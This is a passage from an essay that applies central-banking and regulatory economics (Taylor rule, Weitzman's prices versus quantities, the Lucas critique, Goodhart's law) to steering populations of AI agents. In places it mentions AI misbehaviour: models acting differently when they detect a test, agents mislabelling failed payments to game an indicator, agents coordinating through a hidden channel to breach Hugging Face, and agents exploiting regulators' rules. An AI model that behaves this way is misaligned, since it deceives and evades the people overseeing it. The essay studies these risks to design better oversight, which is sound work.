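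To illustrate Barlevy's version of the argument, suppose that either 50% or 90% of a disturbance carries over from each quarter to the next, with equal odds, and that the bank has to decide in advance how much of it to offset. The midpoint is 70%, but slow-fading disturbances accumulate, so underestimating them does more harm than overestimating quick ones. The best choice is therefore about 82%, or about 77% for a bank that wants to limit the worst case. Both methods lead to a stronger response than the midpoint here, though both can lead to a weaker one when the strength of the lever is uncertain.

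People's expectations create another exception. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) adds them to Brainard's model. With the same lever, which has an average effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a cautious bank closes 80% of any gap. If a surprise shock pushes inflation two points below target, the bank moves the lever by 1.6 and inflation ends up, on average, 0.4 points too low.

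If firms see the shock coming, they also foresee that the bank will fall short, so they raise their prices by less. That widens the gap from 2 points to 2.5. The bank closes 80% of that gap, a move of 2 points, and inflation still ends up half a point too low. The bank has taken the large, uncertain step it wanted to avoid and missed by more. Dupraz and colleagues find that it would do better to commit in advance to a full response to foreseen shocks, if people believe the promise.

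A policymaker therefore has to know which kind of uncertainty is present before choosing between a small move and a large one. In a population of AI agents, all the kinds could be present at once. A faulty update might double the number of requests for an hour or for a month, and the effect of a fee on those requests is equally unknown. The theory gives no general rule for choosing the size of the move when the kinds are mixed.

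### The Great Inflation and the wrong reading of the indicator

Inflation in the United States rose from below 2% in the early 1960s to more than 14% in 1980. The Fed had the lever it needed throughout this period, which economists call the Great Inflation, but they still disagree about why the Fed used it so badly.

One explanation is that the Fed broke the Taylor principle. *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (Clarida, Galí and Gertler, 2000) estimates that the Fed raised its interest rate by about 0.83 points for each one-point rise in expected inflation before 1979, and by about 2.15 points afterwards. *The Rules-Discretion Cycle in Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (Taylor, 2011) links this failure to a wider shift in the 1960s towards case-by-case intervention to keep the economy stable.

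Athanasios Orphanides, who worked at the Fed, objected that such studies used figures nobody had at the time. Statistical agencies revise economic data for years, and nobody can measure trend output directly. In *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* (2003), he reconstructed what policymakers had known in the 1970s. They took years to recognise that productivity growth had slowed, so they overestimated the economy's capacity and thought it was running far below it.

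Under Taylor's formula, such an error leads to the wrong interest rate. If inflation is 6% and output is on trend, the formula gives a rate of 10%. If officials wrongly believe that output is 6% below trend, it gives 7%, and the real interest rate is 1% instead of 4%. Orphanides found that a rule like Taylor's, using the data available at the time, would have set rates close to those the Fed actually chose. In his account, the Fed responded firmly enough to inflation but far too strongly to a shortfall in output that it had misjudged.

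A rule would have helped if the Fed simply responded too weakly to inflation, but if the Fed misread the economy, a rule that relied on the same reading would have repeated the mistake. Orphanides's evidence makes it hard to believe that a formula alone would have prevented the Great Inflation, though it does not excuse officials for trusting such an uncertain estimate for so long.

Steering AI agents by comparing their activity with a "normal" level has the same problem. Nobody has established a trend for the number of agents or their transaction volume, and both may grow for good reasons. An indicator that doesn't depend on such a trend, like the share of payments that fail, would be safer.

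Under Paul Volcker, who became chairman in 1979, the Fed corrected course by letting the federal funds rate rise to about 19% in 1981. Inflation fell below 4% by 1983, but unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982.

### When the lever reaches the end of its range

People can hold cash, which pays no interest, so central banks cannot push interest rates far below zero. A few, including the European Central Bank, have gone slightly below. In a deep recession, with inflation at 0.5% and output 6% below trend, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of −1.25%.

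The Fed reached this limit in the financial crisis. Between September 2007 and April 2008, it cut the federal funds rate from 5.25% to 2%, including a cut of 0.75 points at an unscheduled meeting. It then paused because inflation was well above 2% and rising. When the crisis deepened in September 2008, it could cut by at most two more points. By December the rate was near zero, where it stayed for seven years. The Fed turned to buying bonds and promising to keep rates low, and the effects of these measures were harder to predict than those of an ordinary cut.

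A limit of this kind changes the case for caution. Saving the last rate cuts for later makes little sense if acting early might prevent the need for them. For raising rates from zero, Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015) calculated that the risk of hitting zero again justified waiting two to three quarters longer before the first increase. Raising rates too early might leave the Fed with no room to cut, whereas it could correct a late increase by raising rates further. Waiting meant the Fed had to be ready to raise rates quickly once the danger receded.

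Most levers on AI agents would have a similar limit. An operator can encourage more activity by removing a fee, but would then need a subsidy to go further.

### The late response of 2021 and the dispute over what worked

In May 2021, American consumer prices were 5% higher than a year earlier. The Fed expected the post-pandemic shortages to pass, and it had promised to keep rates near zero until employment recovered. It did not raise rates until March 2022, when consumer price inflation was above 8%. Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 10% even at 6% inflation with output on trend. The Fed raised its rate by a total of 5.25 points in 16 months.

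Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022 and fell to 3% a year later. On the measure the Fed targets, inflation fell from 4.4% in March 2023 to 2.7% in March 2024, according to Jefferson. Unemployment stayed below 4% through 2023, although the economist Lawrence Summers had said in June 2022 that containing inflation might take five years of unemployment above 5%.

Many economists attribute the fall in inflation mostly to the end of the shortages. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) attributed most of the initial surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of particular goods, rather than to an overheated labour market. Such problems can fade without central bank action. The timing also fits this explanation, since inflation began to fall about three months after the first interest rate increase, while the average published estimate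 is that the full effect on prices takes 29 months.

In the Fed's defence, mortgage rates began rising before its first increase in March 2022. Lenders expected the increases, and the average rate on a new 30-year mortgage rose from about 3.1% at the end of 2021 to about 4.2% in the week of the first one. Figura and Waller (2022), in *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us about the Likelihood of a Soft Landing?*, had also argued that higher rates could reduce the unusually large number of unfilled jobs without putting many people out of work, and vacancies did fall sharply. Bernanke and Blanchard themselves thought that the effects of a tight labour market would last longer than those of the shortages, so bringing inflation all the way down would require a better balance between the demand for workers and the supply.

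The two accounts are partly compatible, because repaired supply chains could explain the fast initial fall and higher rates could explain why inflation did not settle at 4% or 5%. They disagree about what would have happened if the Fed had done nothing, which no one can observe. Brainard's *k* therefore remains uncertain even after the largest rate increase in four decades.

Using a lever well can even hide its effect. If a caretaker turned the heating up by exactly the right amount whenever the weather got colder, the flats would stay at 20 degrees, and the records would show no connection between the dial and the indoor temperature. Jefferson describes a similar problem with inflation and unemployment. The measured link between them has weakened in recent decades, and some researchers think this is partly because central banks became better at controlling inflation. An operator who managed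 a population of agents well could likewise lose the evidence needed to keep managing it well.

### Central-bank instruments in a model of AI agents

*Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026) applies economic theory directly to a population of AI agents. The agents belong to families that do different kinds of work, such as reasoning or monitoring, and share resources such as memory and GPUs, the chips that run AI models. A central program, the orchestrator, divides the resources and sets the size of each family. A family grows when one more agent adds more value than it costs to run, and shrinks when it adds less.

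Garnier compares the orchestrator to a central bank and calls the analogy "precise". The weights the orchestrator places on each family's output correspond to interest rates, its allocation of resources corresponds to government spending, and a condition for stability corresponds to the Taylor rule. The paper describes conditions under which the population settles into one pattern, could settle into any of several, or cycles endlessly. In one numerical example, 50% more GPUs enlarge a content-generating family by 58%, while a monitoring family shrinks by 11%. An operator could use such predictions to estimate a change's effects before making it.

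Garnier's equations do not produce these numbers. The examples value output on a logarithmic scale, where each 1% increase is worth the same amount at any level of output, so more GPUs raise a family's output without changing the value of adding another agent to it. Under the equations, a family's size equals its weight times a number for its returns to scale, divided by the cost of an agent. For the content family this is 0.25 × 0.7 / 1 = 0.175 both before and after the new GPUs arrive, but the paper reports growth from 6.2 to 9.8. The families also do not affect one another's size, so the reported cycles cannot occur. The general theorems cover other ways of valuing output too, but the paper has no valid numerical example to support them.

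The comparison with central banking is also looser than Garnier suggests. A central bank's priorities define its target, and it moves the interest rate to reach that target. In the model, the orchestrator's priorities are the lever. The Taylor rule is a formula for resetting the rate when an indicator changes, while Garnier's stability condition describes a property of the system and includes no indicator. The model therefore leaves out most of what makes a central bank's work difficult.

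Some of its assumptions would hold outside the model. Treating the number of agents as a smooth quantity is reasonable when there are millions of them. A single orchestrator is realistic inside one company, which can start and stop its own agents and see what they cost, but not on the open web, where agents belong to many owners and no one can set the size of each family.

The orchestrator also has full information about what each family produces and how the families affect one another. Garnier acknowledges that real operators would see only noisy measurements, and that without full information the outcome may not be the best available. Given the experience of the 1970s, the assumption of full information seems the most likely to cause trouble. The model also has no delays, since the orchestrator acts on the population's present state and the agents respond at once.

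Finally, the agents are passive and do what their configuration and the orchestrator's signals determine. Garnier treats this as a starting point for later work on agents with their own objectives. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, doubts that people will be able to state such objectives fully or check them from outside. One of his examples is a trading system trained on decades of falling interest rates. It may learn to always hold long-term bonds, because that paid off throughout training, and keep holding them when rates rise. A central bank that raised rates expecting the system to sell would have misjudged the effect of the increase.

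He also cites experiments in which some models behaved differently when they detected signs of a test. An operator could therefore measure *k* carefully in a trial and still get the wrong value for ordinary use. The cost of running an agent is the part of Garnier's model that carries over most easily, because owners have a reason to run fewer agents when each one costs more. But the paper is purely theoretical and gives no estimate of how many fewer they would run or how soon they would cut back.

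## Setting a price or setting a limit

An operator who can't predict how far a fee would reduce the activity of AI agents could cap that activity instead. An operator who knew the costs of the agents' owners could find a fee that produces the same result as any limit, so the choice wouldn't matter. Without that knowledge, the operator must choose between a fee, which sets the price of one more request but leaves the number of requests uncertain, and a limit, which fixes the number but leaves the cost to owners uncertain.

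### When a fee beats a limit

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1974) showed that the slopes of the marginal cost and marginal benefit curves determine which kind of uncertainty does more harm. He also rejected the common view that setting a price takes less information than setting a quantity, since finding the right level for either takes the same facts.

Take a service that gets 100 million requests a day from agents, so many that it is slow for everyone. Owners who have to cut requests drop the least valuable ones first, so each further cut costs them more. Call the rate of that increase *c*. Everyone else gains from a faster service, but each further cut helps less, and *b* is the rate of that decrease. If *s*² is the variance of the operator's error about the owners' costs, the advantage of a fee over a limit is

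*s*²(*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

The fee is better if the result is positive, and the limit is better if it is negative. More uncertainty about costs makes the choice matter more but does not change which lever is better.

The operator's best guess is that owners should cut 10 million requests. At that point, dropping another thousand requests would cost owners $20 and benefit everyone else by $20, so the operator can either charge $20 per thousand or cap requests at 90 million. The true cost is equally likely to be $6 higher or $6 lower, which makes *s*² 36.

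In the first case, each further million cut raises the owners' cost by $2 per thousand and lowers the benefit by $1 per thousand. The formula gives 36 × (2 − 1) / 8 = 4.5, so the fee is better by $4,500 a day. The second case swaps the slopes, which gives 36 × (1 − 2) / 2 = −18, so the limit is better by $18,000 a day.

| | *c* = 2, *b* = 1 | *c* = 1, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal cut if costs are high or low | 8 or 12 million | 8 or 12 million |
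| Cut under the fee | 7 or 13 million | 4 or 16 million |
| Cut under the limit | 10 million | 10 million |
| Average daily loss under the fee | $1,500 | $24,000 |
| Average daily loss under the limit | $6,000 | $6,000 |

When the owners' costs rise slowly, a small error in the fee greatly changes the number of requests. Weitzman thought planners unsure of the slopes would often prefer limits, because a price can go disastrously wrong in more situations.

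### Why a nearby cliff favours a limit

Near a point of sudden failure, *b* becomes very large because the last few cuts prevent most of the damage. Suppose the service in the first case crashes above 91 million requests a day. Under the $20 fee, it gets 93 million whenever costs are high, so it crashes half the time. A $24 fee would prevent the crashes, but owners would then cut 15 million requests when costs are low, and the average loss would be $7,500 a day. The limit now results in a smaller loss, $6,000 a day. It also still prevents crashes if costs are further from the estimate than the operator thought possible.

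Combining a price with a limit can do better than either alone. If the operator issues allowances for 90 million requests and sells extra ones at $24 per thousand, owners buy another million when costs are high, and the average loss falls to $3,750. The service could still crash if costs were higher than expected. *Regulating by prices, quantities or both* (Hepburn, 2006) reviews such hybrids, with applications to climate change and transport.

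Limits also do better if the costs and benefits of cutting requests rise together. In a sudden rush, requests may be worth more to their owners just when congestion does the most harm. If both rise by $6 in the first case, the ideal cut stays at 10 million, which the limit achieves, while the fee leads to a cut of only 7 million.

However, a limit protects against a sudden jump in harm only if it applies to the quantity that causes the jump. A catch quota fixes how many fish are caught, but the danger depends on how many remain. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe later work in which Weitzman found that a tax does better than tradable quotas when managers don't know how many young fish the stock will produce. With a tax, fishing becomes unprofitable once fish are scarce, so a manager can set the tax to leave a chosen number in the sea.

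### Many owners and tradable limits

When there are many owners, a single fee also leads those who can cut most cheaply to cut the most, without the operator needing to know who they are. Suppose ten equal owners share the service in the second case, and their costs vary independently. High and low costs partly cancel out, and the fee beats equal fixed quotas by $14,400 a day. If the owners can trade their quotas, the limit again beats the fee, by $1,800 a day.

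These gains shrink if the owners' costs move together, and owners whose costs are perfectly correlated are equivalent to one big owner. Owners whose agents run on the same model could come close to this, for example if an update makes all the agents need more requests for each task. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that if several jurisdictions' uncertainties are independent, each can choose between a price and a limit by comparing its own two slopes. The use of the same few models in many countries makes independence less likely.

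Trading allowances can also do harm. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed limits may work better than tradable ones when the regulated activities are not perfect substitutes. If one set of allowances covered two databases, owners could use most of them on one database and overload it.

The comparison assumes that the lever stays fixed for a while. As Weitzman pointed out, the choice between a price and a limit wouldn't matter if the regulator could adjust continually and everyone responded at once. In Pizer and Prest's *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, firms can trade allowances across time, so today's price reflects what they expect from the next update. A government that updates the limit in the public interest can then get the best result in every period. For AI agents, much would depend on whether owners trusted the operator to update the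 limit that way.

### The interest rate or the money supply

Central banks have faced a similar choice. A bank can set the interest rate and supply as much money as people want at that rate, or fix the money supply and let the rate move. Poole (1970), in *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model*, showed that the better choice depends on where the disturbances come from.

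Suppose each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers both output and the demand for money by 1%, and each 1% rise in output raises the demand for money by 1%. If a burst of spending would add 2% to output, output grows by the full 2% when the interest rate is fixed. When the money supply is fixed instead, people compete for the money they need for purchases, the rate rises by one point, and output grows by only 1%.

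Now suppose people want to hold 2% more money for reasons unrelated to spending. If the bank fixes the interest rate, it supplies the extra money and output stays the same. If it fixes the money supply, the rate rises by one point and output falls by 1%.

A fixed money supply therefore works better against spending shocks, and a fixed interest rate works better against shocks to the demand for money. With these numbers, the two policies perform equally well when money-demand shocks have three times the variance of spending shocks. Poole also showed that a combination is never worse than either. In the case where the two perform equally well, supplying 2% more money for each point that the rate rises would reduce the average squared miss by a quarter.

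The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Monetary Policy Instruments* (1989) noted that many central banks had moved away from targets for the quantity of money. Leeper and Roush (2003) describe the later adoption of interest rates as nearly universal, and estimates of money demand as frustratingly unstable. *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Macroeconometric Model* tested both levers on a model of the US economy. It found that controlling interest rates and controlling the money supply were about equally good at steadying total output, but that controlling the money supply made stock prices and some parts of output much more variable.

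For AI agents, the equivalent choice is between fixing the price of computing power and fixing its amount. If owners reserve capacity as a precaution, a cap leaves less for agents with work to do. Under a fixed price, those agents are unaffected as long as there is spare capacity. If the agents become more active, a cap restrains them automatically. The comparison fails when a new model does the same work with half the computing power. Activity could double under a cap, and a fixed price wouldn't prevent growth either, because each task would cost half as much.

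### Announcing a price or discovering it

An operator can also let participants bid, so that the price rises until demand fits the limit. The economist Lynne Kiesling, on her blog Knowledge Problem, distinguishes "prices to devices", which an administrator calculates and sends out, from "prices from devices", which result from bids. With bidding, the operator doesn't have to guess the fee, but someone still has to choose the limit.

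Kiesling helped design an early trial of such bidding, the GridWise Olympic Peninsula project, which ran in the north-western United States from early 2006 to March 2007. *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes how the project divided 112 homes about evenly among a control group and three kinds of electricity contract. One contract had a fixed price, another had higher prices at set times of day, and the third, used by about 30 homes, had a price that changed every five minutes. A commercial building, municipal water pumps and backup generators also took part in the market.

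Each owner of a real-time thermostat chose a temperature and a comfort setting, and software placed the bids. For example, an owner might want 22 degrees in summer, accept up to 26, and choose a setting that makes the thermostat bid two standard deviations above the average price at 26 degrees. If the average is $50 per megawatt-hour and the standard deviation is $10, the thermostat bids $60 when the room reaches 24 degrees, and the air conditioning runs if the market price is lower.

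The limit applied to a feeder (a local power line) that existed only in software. The participants were in different places, but the project treated them as if they shared one line that could bring in up to 1,500 kilowatts, later 500 and then 750. The flow exceeded the limit in only one of more than 100,000 five-minute intervals, when it reached 520 kilowatts against a limit of 500. However, the software left out homes whose meters failed to report in time, and on average only 55% to 80% of the expected data arrived, depending on the group.

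Peak demand fell by about 5% under the 750-kilowatt limit and by up to 20% under the 500-kilowatt limit. With the generators' contribution included, weekly peaks on the line fell by an average of 19% and almost 30%, respectively. The project estimated these reductions by using the devices' bids to calculate how much power they would have used at an average price. The effect was weaker in a very cold week because few homes could put off heating. When the project then raised the limit, demand stayed above its estimated normal level for nearly half a day.

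The effect on bills is less certain. Households kept paying their usual utility bills during the trial. The project gave each household a cash account, deducted what its electricity would have cost under the trial contract, and paid out the remainder. Compared with the control group, homes saved 2% with a fixed price, 30% with time-of-day prices and 27% with real-time prices. But the real-time homes used as much electricity as the control group, an average of 47 kilowatt-hours a day from April to December. Hammerstrom and colleagues thought the real-time price had probably been too low in winter, so part of the 27% saving may reflect that low price.

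Later summaries differ. *Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration Project begins two year data collection* reports savings of about 10% and a peak reduction of 15%. Kiesling reports savings of 27% and a peak reduction of 15 to 17%, and describes the feeder's limit as real.

On average, the announced time-of-day prices did at least as well as bidding. Homes with these prices used the least electricity, 39 kilowatt-hours a day, and the least at peak times. But their demand jumped when the expensive hours began or ended. The prices also followed a timetable regardless of whether the line was short of capacity, whereas bidding had its effect when it was.

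The project used both a price and a limit for the water pumps. Their operators feared that the reservoirs would run low, so the project agreed that pump shutdowns would be offered only while the water was within three feet of full.

Kiesling argues that AI governance needs this kind of self-correction. She wrote this after a group of agents coordinated through a hidden channel for about three months and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A market could ration computing power among such agents, but their hidden messages would not pass through it, and the harm did not come from using too much computing power. The thermostats also bid by a formula the project had written, whereas an AI agent might bid strategically.

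### Fees and limits for AI agents

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. The fee Tomašev and colleagues propose for cluttering shared data is one example. Their tiny tax on interactions is also meant to discourage agents from bargaining by brute force or repeatedly probing one another for weaknesses. Researchers have begun to test taxes on agents in simulations.

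A tax on interactions suits harm that builds up gradually across many different owners. The operator has to define what counts as one message and then count them. Owners would pay the tax, and businesses would pass some of the cost on to customers. At a tenth of a cent per message, a spammer who sent ten million messages would owe $10,000, while a shopper whose agent asked 200 suppliers for a quote would owe 20 cents. The tax would hardly deter an agent that needed only one message to steal $5,000. Owners could also avoid it by packing many requests into one message, or by merging several agents into one so that their exchanges became internal.

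The case for a fee is stronger for shared data. In the earlier example of a cluttered database, each note slowed 200 agents by a tenth of a second, however many notes were already there. The benefit slope *b* is therefore zero, and a fee equal to the harm gives the best result whatever the notes are worth to the agents that write them. If the database instead failed once it was full, a limit on its size would be safer.

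Measuring the harm is harder. Tomašev and colleagues would compare each new entry with verified existing ones and charge the owner of the agent that wrote it if it was redundant. An agent could avoid the charge by rewording a useless note, and an owner would have to pay when their agent independently confirmed an important measurement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful.

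A simple rule may be easier to enforce than a fee. Weitzman gave the example of an open-pit mine, where inspectors can hardly measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but can easily check what equipment the mine has installed. A database operator could likewise require every agent to run a standard check for duplicates before writing to the database.

Caps on computing power or on calls to a service make most sense where the capacity is known. The operator has to meter use and know which accounts belong to the same owner, or owners could get around the cap by opening more accounts. Owners could also move to a provider the cap doesn't cover. Even if a cap involves no payment, owners lose out when the service refuses their requests, and a first-come, first-served cap could turn away a hospital's booking agent while letting spam through. Tradable allowances would let the hospital buy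 more access if it could afford to. If the operator gave allowances out free according to past use, the largest users would receive the most valuable share.

It is much harder to set a cap that prevents a group of agents from suddenly becoming dangerously capable. Nobody knows how much computing power a group would need to become that capable, or whether computing power is the right quantity to limit.

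An operator can also pay for good behaviour, and the payments can sometimes be temporary. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which two agents each choose to hunt or gather. If both hunt, each gets 5, and if both gather, each gets 2. An agent that hunts alone gets nothing, while the other gets 4. Hunting is the better choice only if the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to hunt, so both may settle for gathering. A bonus of slightly more than 2 for hunting would make it the better choice whatever the other agent did, and the operator could stop paying once both hunted reliably.

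To use the method, the operator must know the game, observe the agents' current strategies and have a list of possible learning rules that includes the true one, but doesn't need to know in advance which one is true. The agents in the model respond only to their current strategies and rewards, and do not try to predict what the operator will do next.

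## When those being steered learn the rule

Taxpayers, traders and firms try to predict what the authorities will do, and they change their behaviour accordingly. A lever can therefore stop working soon after policymakers come to rely on it. Economists describe this problem with the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law, two ideas from the mid-1970s that people often confuse.

### The Lucas critique

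In the early 1970s, economists used large statistical models of how people spend, invest and set prices to advise governments. They compared two policies by running the model once with each. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that such models forecast the next few quarters well, but argued that they could not show what a different policy would do. Their equations describe decisions people made under the old policy. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations too.

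One of his examples is a tax credit for buying machinery. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and the buyer pays 14% interest. Having the machine for a year then costs $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of every machine, now and later, to $90, which reduces the yearly cost by only $2.90.

Now suppose the credit is available every other year. A firm that buys in a credit year pays $90 plus $12.60 in interest, and a year later it owns a machine worth $85, because new ones cost $100 again. The machine has cost it $17.60 for the year. In a year without the credit, the cost is $37.50, because next year's credit will lower the machine's resale value. The difference is $19.90, almost seven times the effect of the permanent credit. For a credit that lasts one year and then disappears for five on average, Lucas put the ratio at about 4.5. He assumed that firms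 adjust fully within a year, and thought more realistic delays would reduce these ratios somewhat.

The same thing could happen in a marketplace for AI agents. If the operator dropped its fee for one hour, agents would move work into that hour from the hours around it. The surge would be a poor guide to the effect of a permanently lower fee.

Lucas also applied the argument to the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Some economists thought a government could use it to raise employment by allowing more inflation. In Lucas's model, each firm sees its own price but not the general price level. If firms expect prices to rise by 3% but prices rise by 5%, each firm thinks part of the extra increase reflects demand for its own product, so it produces more. Once firms expect 5%, a 5% rise no longer leads them to produce more.

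Surprises also have less effect the more policymakers use them. If shocks to general prices and to a firm's own market have the same variance, the firm attributes half of any unexpected price rise to its own market. If the variance of the general shocks triples, that share falls to a quarter.

Lucas's remedy was to study how people's decisions depend on the policy rule. This works best if the government announces the rule and people understand it, since otherwise they learn about it slowly and irregularly. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He argued that nobody can work out the results of discretion in advance, but he did not claim that rules always produce better results.

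### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money supply to help control inflation. The Bank of England had some reason for confidence, because one of its economists had concluded that equations for the demand for money were accurate enough to guide policy. Hacche soon re-examined that finding using newer data in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

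Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had followed national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the chosen measures had often done worst. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) joking at a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

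Chance could explain part of the pattern, because a bank that picks the measure with the best record out of several has probably picked one that was partly lucky. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes Andersen's finding that in each of several developed economies, the targeted measure behaved differently from the others. That fits with a public that reacts to targets, although lucky selection could also contribute.

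To see how the two ideas differ, suppose the marketplace operator raises its fee whenever more than 2% of payments fail. Agents that see failures approaching 2% might rush to send their requests before the fee goes up. The indicator is still accurate, but behaviour has changed with the policy, as Lucas warned. Alternatively, owners might have their agents mark failed payments as "pending". The indicator then no longer measures how many payments fail, which is Goodhart's problem.

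Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is somewhat more general, because it also covers the authorities' behaviour. Officials who set a target want to show that they met it, so they may act differently themselves or overlook manipulation by others.

### Britain's money targets

*Debate on finetuning the basic issues* (2023) reports that Britain relied on frequent changes to taxes and spending in the mid-1970s, with five major packages between the spring budgets of 1973 and 1975. Congdon's *Some aspects of the transmission mechanism* recounts that Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, rejected both this approach and controls on incomes.

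In March 1980 the British government published four years of declining targets for £M3, a measure of cash and most sterling bank deposits. Central banks that announced money growth in advance hoped to anchor people's expectations and so reduce inflation with little loss of output (Milbourne 1990, *Money and Finance*). The results for £M3 were as follows.

| Financial year | Target planned in March 1980 | Target in force | Actual growth |
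|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 7–11% | about 19% |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 6–10% | about 13% |
| 1982–83 | 5–9% | 8–12% | about 11% |
| 1983–84 | 4–8% | 7–11% | about 10% |

Judged by £M3, policy in 1980 was far too loose, but almost every other indicator suggested it was tight. The pound was very strong, unemployment was rising towards three million, and inflation fell from about 22% in May 1980 to below 4% in mid-1983. The government cut its interest rate from 17% to 12% between July 1980 and March 1981, even though money was growing much faster than planned.

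£M3 had stopped being a good guide for several reasons. Until June 1980, a rule called the "corset" had penalised banks whose deposits grew too fast, and banks had avoided the penalties by arranging loans that £M3 did not include. When the government abolished the corset, much of this lending came back into £M3, which jumped by about 5% in a month. High interest rates also drew savings into bank deposits, so raising rates could increase £M3 when officials wanted it to fall.

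Officials then began to manage the £M3 figure itself. The government sold more debt to the public than it needed to cover its deficit, which reduced bank deposits, and the Bank of England returned the cash to the banking system by buying companies' short-term debts. In October 1985 the government stopped doing this and suspended the £M3 target, and in 1987 it gave up on such targets. The episode does not prove Goodhart's law, since the end of the corset would have distorted £M3 even if nobody had been targeting it. But a single published number had turned out to be a bad basis for setting interest rates.

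### The pound leaves the Exchange Rate Mechanism

In October 1990, Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism, whose members promised to keep their currencies within fixed bands against one another. The pound's central rate was 2.95 German marks, and the government promised not to let the pound fall below about 2.78. Anyone could observe the exchange rate exactly, so this target avoided the trouble with £M3.

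Traders could also see how much harm keeping the promise might do. By 1992, Germany was keeping interest rates high to contain inflation after reunification, while Britain was in recession. Most British mortgages had variable rates, so raising interest rates to defend the pound would quickly hurt millions of households.

On 16 September 1992, with traders selling pounds heavily, the government raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% in the morning. In the afternoon it announced an increase to 15% for the next day. The Bank of England spent billions of pounds' worth of foreign currency buying pounds, but the selling continued, and that evening Britain left the mechanism. The rate was back at 10% the next day. The Treasury later estimated the loss at £3.3 billion.

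The increases did so little because the extra interest was small compared with what a trader stood to gain if the pound fell. A trader who borrowed £100 million and changed it into marks at 2.78 to the pound received 278 million marks. If the pound fell to 2.50, as it did within weeks, repaying the loan took 250 million marks and the trader kept the other 28 million, worth about £11 million. If the pound stayed at 2.78, a week's borrowing at 15% cost about £290,000, less any interest earned on the marks. The bet was therefore worth making if the chance of such a fall within the week was above 2.6%. At an interest rate of 10%, the figure was 1.7%.

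### What changes if the traders are AI agents

Brunnermeier presented his paper on AI in finance at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026. He warned that AI agents could leave central banks at a lasting disadvantage in such contests, and concluded that the banks should prepare to use blunt rules, which make few distinctions and leave little discretion.

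Brunnermeier starts by defining understanding relative to a particular question. Someone understands a thing if no further correct detail about how it works would change their answer to that question. Aspirin went on sale in 1899 and a scientist explained its mechanism only in 1971, but the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it, so by this definition society already understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it. The definition also covers the Lucas critique, because a bank may understand how traders behave under its present policy and still not understand how they would respond to a new one.

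Unlike aspirin, AI agents adapt to those who regulate them. Brunnermeier's next premise is that they may come to anticipate a central bank better than it can anticipate them, which he calls asymmetric understanding. The agents' training data include the bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions, but nobody can translate the agents' decision rules into terms that economists use.

He compares it to a 2016 match in the board game Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake. The asymmetry disappeared once they worked out why the move was strong, so by his own example it need not be permanent.

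If the premise holds, Lucas's remedy fails. Economists can predict how people will respond to a new rule if they know people's goals and constraints, and if these stay the same when the policy changes. An AI agent's goals are hidden in its model's numerical weights, and its behaviour can change with a new prompt, more training or the expectation of being monitored. Lucas had said his remedy would work only if the observers and the observed shared "a common view" of what both must forecast. Market prices would also become less informative to a central bank, which can learn from a price only if it knows roughly how traders turned their information into trades.

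This matters mostly because traders and the central bank don't always want the same thing. Usually they can work together. Traders who foresee a rate increase push up long-term rates themselves, which saves the bank some of the work. But their interests conflict when the bank defends a price, as Britain did, or might have to rescue traders. Traders could borrow so much that raising rates would cause a financial crisis, and the bank might notice only after they had done so.

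Brunnermeier concludes that a detailed rule gives AI agents more gaps to exploit. Discretion does not help much, because the agents would find the patterns in past decisions. Central banks have traditionally been vague about whom they would rescue, but he thinks AI agents would see through that too. He is left with blunt rules and, where a central bank must stay unpredictable, true randomisation within announced bounds.

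In bank regulation, a blunt rule can remove the incentive to mislabel loans. Suppose a detailed rule requires $8 of a bank's own money for every $100 of risky loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of safe ones. A bank that passes off $100 of risky loans as safe needs $6.40 less of its own money. If the rule instead requires $5 for every $100 of loans, the bank gains nothing by mislabelling them. But safe loans now need more than three times as much of the bank's own money, while risky ones need less, so the bank has a reason to make more risky loans. Brunnermeier acknowledges this kind of drawback when writing about blunt instruments: "that is a retreat, and it should be named as one".

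An operator that can inspect only one of its ten services each day should choose which one at random, because agents would learn a fixed timetable and misbehave wherever no inspection was due. With random inspections, even an agent that knows everything about the operator can work out only that it has a 10% chance of being caught. If misbehaviour earns $100 and a caught agent forfeits that gain, any fine above $900 means that misbehaving loses money on average.

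### How well the case for blunt rules holds up

Brunnermeier draws support from *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), in which the economist Gabriel Carroll studied an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do. Carroll proved that paying the worker a fixed share of output gives such an employer the best worst-case guarantee.

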